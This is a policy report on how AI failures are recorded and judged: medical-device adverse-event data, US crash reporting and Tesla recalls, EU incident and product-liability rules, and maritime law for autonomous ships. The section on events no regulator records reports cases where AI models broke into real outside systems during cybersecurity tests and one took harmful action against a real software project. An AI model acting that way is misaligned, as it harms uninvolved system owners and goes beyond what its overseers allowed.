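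The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a single system for all its products. The changeover may have slipped, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database in July. The FDA's older systems each ran on different software and were known for being hard to navigate, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). A single system may be easier to search, but researchers would still have to pick out the AI devices by hand unless the FDA also adds codes for AI.

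### What studies of MAUDE have found

Australian researchers published the first systematic analysis of AI devices in MAUDE in 2023. They searched for 508 devices that earlier lists had described as using AI, confirmed this in approval documents and marketing material, and were left with 266 reports on 25 devices from 2015 to October 2021. Two people classified each report independently, then settled their disagreements.

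They attributed 93 percent of the reports to the device and 7 percent to the way people used it. Problems with the data going into the device made up 82 percent of all reports, and errors by the algorithm about 9 percent. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites the study's finding that 16 percent of the reports described actual harm. The harm was unevenly spread:

| Kind of problem | Reports | Reports with harm |
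|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

In 203 of the 218 reports behind the 82 percent figure, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 15 reports, or 6 percent of the total, described flawed data like the blurred brain scan, so the 82 percent figure does not show that AI devices mostly fail because of bad data. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

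Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to be linked to harm, but the reporting threshold may explain part of this. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt. There is often no duty to report a technician's harmless mistake with a working device, so such mistakes are probably missing from the 18 reported use problems.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had classified 91 percent of these as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports, or 63 percent. (The paper also puts more than 98 percent of the reports on fewer than five devices. That doesn't fit its own table, in which the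 four largest product groups have 82 percent.)

Many reports lacked basic facts, and AI devices did worse than devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter most for AI. If the scan reader works well at one hospital and badly at another with older scanners, a regulator who doesn't know where the misses happened cannot see the pattern.

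Some classifications were also misleading. The two reports classed as deaths both involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. Another report, classed as an injury, described a heart analysis that wrongly showed no problem in a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced that error to a human analyst, not the software.

A more basic problem is that some AI faults appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no single patient's result proves this, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy. Nor can a single result prove that a model has become less accurate as the mix of patients has changed. Babic and colleagues suggest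 that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check performance in different groups of patients. This would reveal far more about insufficient training than better codes for single events would, though it also relies on manufacturers to look for weaknesses in their own products.

Even the number of reports depends on how researchers search. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) identified 489 reports, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found, and linked them to 36 devices, or 5.2 percent of the devices in its sample.

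Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices instead of reports. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Software problems appeared for 38 devices, use problems for 31 and output problems for 26. One device could have several kinds of problem. Another 18 had a code meaning there was too little information to classify the problem.

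Use problems look much more common here than in the Australian study, where they made up 7 percent of reports. Counting devices instead of reports probably explains much of the difference, because a mammography machine with 184 reports counts only once. This method gives a better idea of how widespread a kind of problem is, but it gives a device with one minor report the same weight as a device with hundreds.

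### Why report counts are not accident rates

Ren and colleagues found no report or safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices, but manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826, which is more than half of all the recalls in the study. The search may have missed reports that used different product names. Some devices may also have had few users, or users who never reported anything.

The expected number of reports is n × p × r, where n is the number of times people use a device, p is the chance of a reportable event each time, and r is the share of such events that somebody reports. With invented figures for two scan readers:

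| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year (n) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a harmful miss (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful misses | 100 | 50 |
| Share reported (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 5 |

Reader B has half as many reports as reader A but is ten times as dangerous. If reader B's manufacturer started calling hospitals to ask about problems and r rose to 40 percent, reader B would have 20 reports and look worse than reader A, although its software had not changed.

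MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device or what share of events is reported. FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* gives these two gaps as the reasons why nobody can work out how common an event is from the reports alone. Babic and colleagues give an example of how little the counts may mean. Many of the 275 reports on the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

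A lack of reported failures is also weaker evidence of safety than a lack of failures. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 scans without a harmful miss would show with 95 percent confidence that such misses occur in fewer than one scan in 10,000. If hospitals report only one harmful miss in ten, 30,000 scans without a report show only that harmful misses occur in fewer than one scan in 1,000.

### The US crash-reporting order

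Car crashes are easier to notice than missed bleeds, and the United States has a separate reporting rule for crashes that involve automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to a list of carmakers, suppliers and operators. They must report crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The 30 seconds matter because a system that hands over to the driver just before impact would otherwise drop out of the count. The deadline depends on the type of automation and the result of the crash:

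| Result of the crash | Automated driving, such as robotaxis | Partial automation, such as BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, an air bag deploying, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | five days | five days |
| A vehicle towed away | five days | no report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | no report |
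| Only minor damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | no report |

A company has to report based on allegations, including media reports, even if it hasn't verified them. This is sensible for opaque systems, because a company can't delay the report until it understands what the software did. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

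The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Until it took effect, companies had to send a first report on the most serious crashes within one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving partial automation only because a vehicle was towed away. If they had been reporting 100 crashes involving partial automation a month, 30 of them only because of towing, the monthly count would fall to 70 after the change, and partial automation would seem to have become 30 percent safer.

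Totals can also be too high. NHTSA warns that figures in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash.

The order records the circumstances of a crash much better than its causes. Companies must update a report when they learn something materially new about, for example, whether the automation was on, how the vehicle was moving, how severe the injuries were or what data exist, but none of the fields listed for updating covers the cause. Pressure to expand a fleet, limited training data or confusion over a remote adviser's authority could appear only in the narrative, and only if the company chose to mention them. Cruise's reports omitted even a basic fact about the crash, that its vehicle had dragged the injured woman.

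A company can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and parts of the narrative. Outsiders would need these items most to judge the software. For example, if a car hits someone in fog, readers need to know whether its developers meant it to drive in fog.

### The EU's "serious incidents"

The EU's AI Act has a rule written specifically for AI. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must tell national authorities about serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

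- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions, so an event can count even if the system worked as designed. "Indirectly" also covers harm that results from a person's decision, such as a doctor's reliance on a wrong result. The reporting deadline is two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to Jones Walker (2025).

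The rule could help with opacity. The provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the strait, this would have stopped the supplier from replacing the software a week after the collision without first telling the authorities. The rule is less useful for incentives and authority, because the provider writes the report. The company that sold the scan reader, for example, may never learn that the hospital rewarded short waiting times.

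The missed bleed itself would mostly fall outside Article 73. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since the EU's medical device rules already cover injuries. If the software missed more bleeds in people with tremors, because their scans are more often blurred, the provider might have to report that as possible discrimination. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment have their own EU safety laws, and the AI Act exempts them from most of its requirements, including Article 73.

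The rule also has little practical effect yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment has been in force since July 2026. To help providers prepare, the Commission published a draft guide and a reporting template, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft guide does not cover general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. Their providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

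### Events that no regulator has to record

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which has no legal threshold for inclusion. Anyone can submit an event in which AI allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone, and editors group the news reports about each event. Journalists can write about a bonus scheme or a confused chain of command, so the database can contain evidence on all four failure sources that the official forms leave out. But the missed bleed would probably appear only if the family went to a newspaper. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine in San Francisco is much more likely to make the news than a scan reader that fails in a small hospital, and a rising number of entries may simply reflect reporters' growing interest in AI.

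Some AI incidents in 2026 would have been hard to classify on any of these forms. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its general-purpose models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two causes of its cases. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation, and the models recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A form with room for only one cause would leave out either the testers' mistake or the models' misbehaviour, and each needs its own remedy. In a separate case, a model took harmful action against a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security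 Institute. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model in a replay that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which suggests that a mistaken belief about its surroundings was not the main problem. The institute also says that no harm resulted, so the event would probably fall below the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident, even though developers could learn from it.

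### Aviation's Annex 13 as a model

People who want better reporting for AI often point to aviation. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how countries investigate aircraft accidents and serious incidents, including near misses. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. The investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators normally publish a preliminary report after about 30 days and a final report within a year.

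Investigation by people outside the company would solve several problems with the forms. The investigators decide what to record, and they can interview staff about incentives and authority instead of choosing from a list of device problems. Near misses can also qualify for investigation, and the Austin bus incident might have qualified under a similar rule for cars.

Countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under these rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Mark Searle, head of safety at the airline association IATA, said the share has not really improved. China has not published a final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern flight. The final report on the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, was still unpublished in mid-November 2026, five months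 after the usual deadline.

Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told Reuters that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have crashed the plane on purpose. Both problems could be worse in AI investigations. People who can investigate a neural network are scarce and can earn more at the companies they would investigate. A government may also be reluctant to publish findings about a system its own hospitals or armed forces use.

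The number of events is another obstacle. Commercial airlines have a few dozen accidents in a typical year, whereas the FDA receives over two million device reports. Investigating just one in 1,000 of those reports would mean over 2,000 investigations a year. A missed bleed is also harder to notice than an air crash, because someone has to look at the scan again to find it.

Annex 13 therefore seems a better model for robotaxis and ships than for software that reads scans. Hospitals could learn more by having radiologists recheck a random sample of the scans that the software marked as clear. If they found five missed bleeds in 10,000 scans, they could estimate a miss rate of one in 2,000, with a known denominator and without relying on anyone to file a report. They could then investigate those five cases in depth, including why the technician didn't repeat a blurred scan.

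## When software behaviour counts as a defect in law

A hospital may know that its scan-reading software misses one bleed in every 2,000 scans without knowing whether the software is legally defective. That classification can determine whether the maker has to correct every copy and whether an injured patient gets compensation.

Lawyers traditionally distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a weak spot that makes a glass bottle explode. A design defect is a flaw that every item shares, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in minor collisions. A warning defect is missing information, such as a medicine label that does not mention a dangerous interaction with alcohol.

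Errors of learned components are hard to classify under this scheme. Copies of a network are normally identical, so if one car fails to recognise a pedestrian, its network has no flaw that the others lack. Either every car with that version has a design defect or none has. Lawyers often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer alternative, but nobody chose the network's response to that pedestrian, so it is hard to identify one. A warning that the system may make mistakes applies to every such system and does not tell a driver when to expect a mistake.

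### How a US vehicle recall works

In the United States, a vehicle needs a recall if it has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA does not have to show that anyone was negligent.

The process starts with complaints from owners, crash reports from companies, news stories or a formal petition. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA three links to videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA rejects some petitions. In March 2026, it refused to seek a recall of about 2.26 million Teslas after a petition claimed that features such as one-pedal driving made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA had found very few relevant incidents, and its data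 showed that the cars responded as intended.

An NHTSA investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency questions the manufacturer and looks for similar incidents. It may then move to an engineering analysis, with more tests and data. This is the final stage, according to Fortune (2022), after which NHTSA generally decides within a year whether there should be a recall. The manufacturer then normally files the recall, although NHTSA can order one.

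The recall of Tesla's Autopilot in December 2023 went through all these steps. Autopilot is partial automation, like Ford's BlueCruise. The dates come from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) and from NHTSA's own files:

| Step | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA began to examine 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles | 13 August 2021 |
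| Engineering analysis | NHTSA widened the investigation | 8 June 2022 |
| Tentative conclusions | NHTSA and Tesla discussed driver misuse and possible remedies | October to December 2023 |
| Recall | Tesla filed a report covering 2,031,220 cars | 12 December 2023 |
| Remedy | Tesla began to send out new software | about 12 December 2023 |
| Check on the remedy | NHTSA opened a new investigation | 25 April 2024 |

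### Driver misuse as a defect in the car

In its recall report, Tesla described the defect as controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect and left the field for the cause empty. The defect was in the design, which did too little to keep drivers attentive, even though no part had failed and the cars already gave visual and audible warnings.

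In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency explains how it reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard.
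- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA also compared Teslas with other makers' cars and found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a large share of control, which encouraged drivers to trust it, while its checks on the driver were weak. The finding was therefore about the mismatch between Autopilot's level of control and its driver checks, and the same checks might have been adequate for a system that did less.

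Tesla did not accept the analysis and said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. In its report, it insisted that the driver is the operator and must keep both hands on the wheel and pay attention. That is a reasonable account of the driver's duty, but it does not settle whether the car was defective. American law had long allowed foreseeable misuse to count as evidence of a defect. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about pickup truck wheels that broke under heavy loads, an appeals court held that failures caused by foreseeable abuse could help to establish a defect. The Autopilot recall went further, because the misuse was largely inattention and broke nothing on the car.

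A recall like Tesla's is compatible with the NTSB's later focus on the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes. A manufacturer may have to change a design that makes drivers more likely to look at their phones, even when a driver is to blame for doing so.

The remedy made Autopilot's alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By July 2025, 2,002,587 of the cars, or 98.6 percent, had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). Few recalls that require a workshop visit come close to that share, but it does not measure whether the remedy works.

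It is less clear whether the software worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the old and new software began issuing warnings, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

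NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made some related changes through ordinary updates outside the recall. Unlike an ordinary update, a recall requires the company to notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed. But NHTSA does not always insist on a recall. It closed an investigation into Tesla's remote driving feature after the company used updates to improve how the feature detects obstacles and responds to moving objects such as gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

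### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also handle city streets, but the version in customers' cars still needs constant supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after finding 58 incidents in which FSD had broken traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. Fourteen were crashes, and 23 people were injured. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency wants to know whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". Even a fully attentive driver might have had no time to respond in these incidents, whereas drivers in many of the Autopilot crashes had time but were not paying attention.

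Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but a correction for one location would not show that FSD now recognises similar lights elsewhere. The investigation has moved slowly, and NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to supply some of the data it had requested by 19 January.

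In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an older investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA believes there may have been more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

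This case fits the older idea of a design defect better than the red lights do. Glare is a known weakness of cameras, and there is an identifiable alternative in radar, which Tesla's cars also used until the company began to phase it out in 2021. Testing would be needed to show whether radar would have prevented these crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for an internal document on radar, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of either FSD investigation.

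### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

A recall does not compensate people who have already been injured. In the EU, the main law on compensation for injuries from defective products is the Product Liability Directive. The 1985 version left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes clear that it is. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

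Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The directive also requires judges to consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that results from a lack of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under these rules, a manufacturer in Tesla's position could not defend itself simply by pointing to an instruction to watch the road.

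Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the sale. They can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates and machine learning, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in their control, but member states may restrict this defence.

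Suppose the ship in the strait used collision-avoidance software bought in the EU in 2027, and the law of an EU country applies. A fisherman lost a leg in the collision, and his boat sank. He sues the software supplier.

1. **Damage.** He can claim for his injury, including lost income. He cannot claim for the boat, because the directive excludes property used only for work.
2. **Disclosure.** The ship's recorder shows that the software recommended a turn towards his boat. That should make his claim plausible enough for a court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on small boats. The court can protect trade secrets and require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the supplier refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective.
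3. **Proof.** Suppose the supplier discloses everything it has but no longer has the version that was running that night. Without that version, nobody can establish why the software gave its advice. The court may decide that proof is excessively difficult, and the fisherman does not have to explain how the network works to persuade it. He still has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps from records showing that the training data contained hardly any small boats at night. The court then presumes the defect.
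4. **Rebuttal and defences.** The supplier could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the boat was unlit and that no comparable system would have detected it. The officer's decision to follow the advice does not reduce what the supplier owes the fisherman, but the fisherman's own negligence in sailing without lights could.

The third step could decide the case because national courts often require a high degree of probability. If the judge thinks the chance of a defect is 60 percent, the fisherman would probably lose under that standard but might win with the presumption. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

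The presumptions suit the different kinds of opacity quite well. Disclosure deals with secrecy, the rule on excessive difficulty deals with complexity, and a court must also presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required means of logging. But a supplier with no legal duty to keep logs may still benefit from having few. The fisherman in the example can win without the old software version only because other records point to a defect.

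The directive also covers only some of Boison's four failure sources. Sparse training data can make software defective, but penalising officers for rejecting the software's advice, or never settling who is in charge at a port, is not a product defect. Anyone harmed by these failures generally has to prove that the shipping company or the port was at fault.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

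Recent incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems during tests have revived the debate. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours new liability rules, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Uuk says that several other members of the Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, also see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. A provider can be punished under the Act, but a company whose systems an agent damages would also want compensation. It could not get this under the product liability rules, which compensate only individuals and do not make a developer liable for a product it has neither placed on the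 market nor put into service.

### Whose fault is a collision that no person decided on?

The fisherman would have to seek compensation for his boat under collision law, probably from the shipowner. Collision liability has depended on fault for centuries. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, traces its history back to the Rôles d'Oléron, a code of sea law from about 1150. If a moving ship struck an anchored one and the moving ship's crew swore that the collision was not deliberate, the two sides shared the loss equally. According to the code, the victim had to pay half to discourage people from putting a decayed old ship in the way of a better one.

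In *The Woodrop-Sims*, a case from 1815, the English judge Lord Stowell set out four possible outcomes:

| Who was at fault | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Neither ship | Each ship bears its own loss |
| Both ships | They divide the loss |
| Only the damaged ship | The damaged ship |
| Only the other ship | The other ship |

Most countries now divide the loss in proportion to fault when both ships are to blame, but the scheme is otherwise much the same.

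The shipowner is normally liable for an officer's negligence. But the officer in the strait had good reason to trust the software and could not see the boat, so a court might find no negligence. On a ship with no crew, there may be no officer to judge. The owner may have bought well-tested software, and the developer may have followed every standard. If nobody was at fault, the collision belongs in the table's first row, which Lord Stowell illustrated with a storm, and the fisherman bears his own loss.

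Sir Nigel Teare, a former admiralty judge, has said that an error by a ship's AI might well count as "negligent navigation by the computer", just like an error by the officer of the watch (The Maritime Executive, *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?*, 2023). A court would then compare the manoeuvre with what a careful officer would have done, without having to find the person behind the decision. It could also judge crewed and uncrewed ships by the same collision regulations.

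Classifying the software's mistake as bad navigation would help the fisherman but hurt cargo owners, because negligent navigation can protect a shipowner against their claims. Teare discussed such claims, starting with the *CMA CGM Libra*, which ran aground off Xiamen in 2011. British courts held that a defective passage plan had made the ship unseaworthy, so its owner could not make the cargo owners share the cost of the salvage. If software made a similar mistake during the voyage, the owner could argue that the ship was seaworthy and the computer had only navigated badly.

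Cargo owners could reply that the shipowner should have noticed the software was unfit for its purpose. Teare agreed that careless monitoring would be a failure of due diligence, but suspected it would be hard to prove.

The other main proposal is strict liability, under which the owner pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. Maritime law already uses it for pollution and for injuries to passengers. Carey cites five arguments for it by the law scholar Bariş Soyer:

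- Dividing fault among the many parties behind complex software would be slow and expensive.
- Software reflects its designers' ethical choices, which courts may find hard to judge as right or wrong.
- If a system's learning takes it away from what its designers intended, it may be almost impossible to say who was at fault.
- The public may accept autonomous ships more readily if compensation is certain.
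- Courts' decisions in this field have always reflected policy, and policy can change with technology.

The argument about expense seems strongest for someone like the fisherman, who had no say in choosing the software and could hardly afford to investigate it. Strict liability would also make the shipowner bear more of the cost of a thin safety margin. Carey suggests that strict liability may be the logical solution, though with some difficulty.

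Strict liability creates a difficulty when two crewless ships collide. Suppose ship A suffers $1 million in damage and ship B $9 million. If each owner is strictly liable for the other ship's loss, A's owner pays $9 million and B's owner pays $1 million. They exchange losses even if B caused the collision by ignoring the rules. To divide the $10 million sensibly, a court needs to compare how well the two ships behaved, which is much like assessing fault. Strict liability therefore works best for claims by people who were not operating a comparable system, while collisions between ships would still need to be judged against a standard of good navigation.

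### Is every bad decision a defect?

Every automated driving system will sometimes make a bad decision, as every human driver does. If a single bad decision proved a defect, every such system would be defective, and the term "defective" would no longer distinguish dangerous products from acceptable ones.

Under current law, NHTSA looks for an unreasonable risk, while the EU directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or a later update improves it. Neither test specifies how good the software has to be, which could be measured against at least three benchmarks.

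Whether software counts as defective can depend on the standard it is judged against. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and an automated fleet causes 20. In eight of the 20, a careful human would have braked in time, so by that standard the fleet's software failed in those eight crashes. If the standard is the average human driver, the software may have no defect at all, because it causes one-fifth as many serious crashes. If the maker advertised that the cars never hit pedestrians, any crash with a pedestrian would contradict the claim, including one that no human could have avoided.

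Comparison with a careful human is the test most familiar to courts, and NHTSA used a version of it when it asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the Autopilot crashes. The test also makes sense for the victims of the eight crashes, who gain nothing from knowing that 80 other crashes did not happen. But it can be too lenient where machines ought to do better than humans, for example because they can look in all directions at once.

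A fleet average reflects the crashes that automation prevents. But a good average can hide a specific, correctable fault, such as the one that led Waymo to recall its robotaxis for passing stopped school buses. Using an average also requires reliable figures for both the fleet and the drivers it is compared with. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading".

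A maker's claims are useful evidence of what buyers expect. According to 快科技, NHTSA has asked Tesla about 15 marketing statements, including one that FSD can drive in a blizzard, to learn whether they implied more automation than the cars had. If claims were the only test of a defect, however, companies would benefit from promising little. The EU directive avoids this problem because it lets a product's presentation raise the level of safety people expect but does not let a warning excuse an unsafe design.

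The best test to start with is probably whether the software handles a type of situation as well as a careful human would. Judging a single decision as a mistake doesn't tell engineers what to correct. A pattern such as running red lights at intersections like the one in Joppa is a defect that testers can reproduce and a recall can remove, even if the fleet's overall record is good. The fleet's average crash rate would then serve as a second check, for fleets that crash too often without any obvious pattern.

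A broader definition of a defect may be justified for compensation than for recalls. If a regulator treats an isolated error as a defect, it can order a recall even though there is nothing specific to fix. A court that treats the same error as a defect can still make the manufacturer pay for the resulting injury. Unlike the injured person, the manufacturer can spread that cost over all its sales.

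## Applying the ship safety convention SOLAS to autonomous ships

Ships must meet the safety convention SOLAS before they can trade internationally, and many of its rules assume people are on board. For example, a ship on automatic steering in fog must be able to change to manual steering immediately, and the officer of the watch must have a qualified helmsman available without delay. A ship with no crew cannot follow that rule as written, however good its software is. A government that wants to register such a ship needs either a legal way around the rule or a new rule.

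### Legal routes for new technology

States can fit new technology into SOLAS in five ways:

- An equivalent replaces something that SOLAS requires with something at least as effective. SOLAS limits how much of the sea ahead of the bow may be hidden from the bridge, and a flag state might accept cameras instead if trials showed that they gave at least as good a view. It has to report the details to IMO, which passes them on to other countries.
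- An exemption drops a requirement. A flag state can exempt a ship with novel features from rules that would seriously impede research into those features, as long as the ship is safe overall and the countries it visits find its safety arrangements acceptable.
- An agreed interpretation settles what an unclear rule means. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee often issues these as circulars.
- A supplementary code contains detailed rules outside the convention. It can start as voluntary and become binding when states add a reference to it to SOLAS, as they did for the Polar Code in 2017.
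- An amendment changes the convention itself. For most of SOLAS, a country that does nothing after an amendment counts as accepting it. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

The exemption for novel features is of limited use for autonomous ships because it does not cover the chapter on navigation, which contains the rule about the helmsman. It covers the chapters on construction, fire protection, lifesaving equipment and radio. A separate regulation allows exemptions from the navigation chapter for voyages so short or sheltered that full compliance would be unreasonable or unnecessary. A crewless cargo ship on a quiet coastal route might qualify, but one crossing a busy strait at night probably would not.

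Approving an equivalent arrangement under SOLAS, such as a camera system, is quick because a single flag state can do it, but another flag state might reject the same cameras. Amending SOLAS takes years, but the amendment then applies almost everywhere.

### How far interpretation can stretch

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must interpret a treaty according to the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means. A committee resolution does not always amount to such an agreement. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreed interpretations of the whaling convention, because some parties, including Japan, the defendant, had not supported many of them. A country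 that opposed an IMO circular on autonomous ships could likewise argue that the circular is not an agreed interpretation of SOLAS.

The meaning of a treaty's words can still change over time. In 2009 the same court held that an 1858 treaty right to navigate a river for commerce now included carrying tourists. The meaning of "master" could change in a similar way. The STCW convention on seafarers' training defines the master as the person having command of a ship, without specifying where that person must be. It therefore seems reasonable to read the term as including a person in an office ashore, but not software, because software is not a person and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) also requires every ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers.

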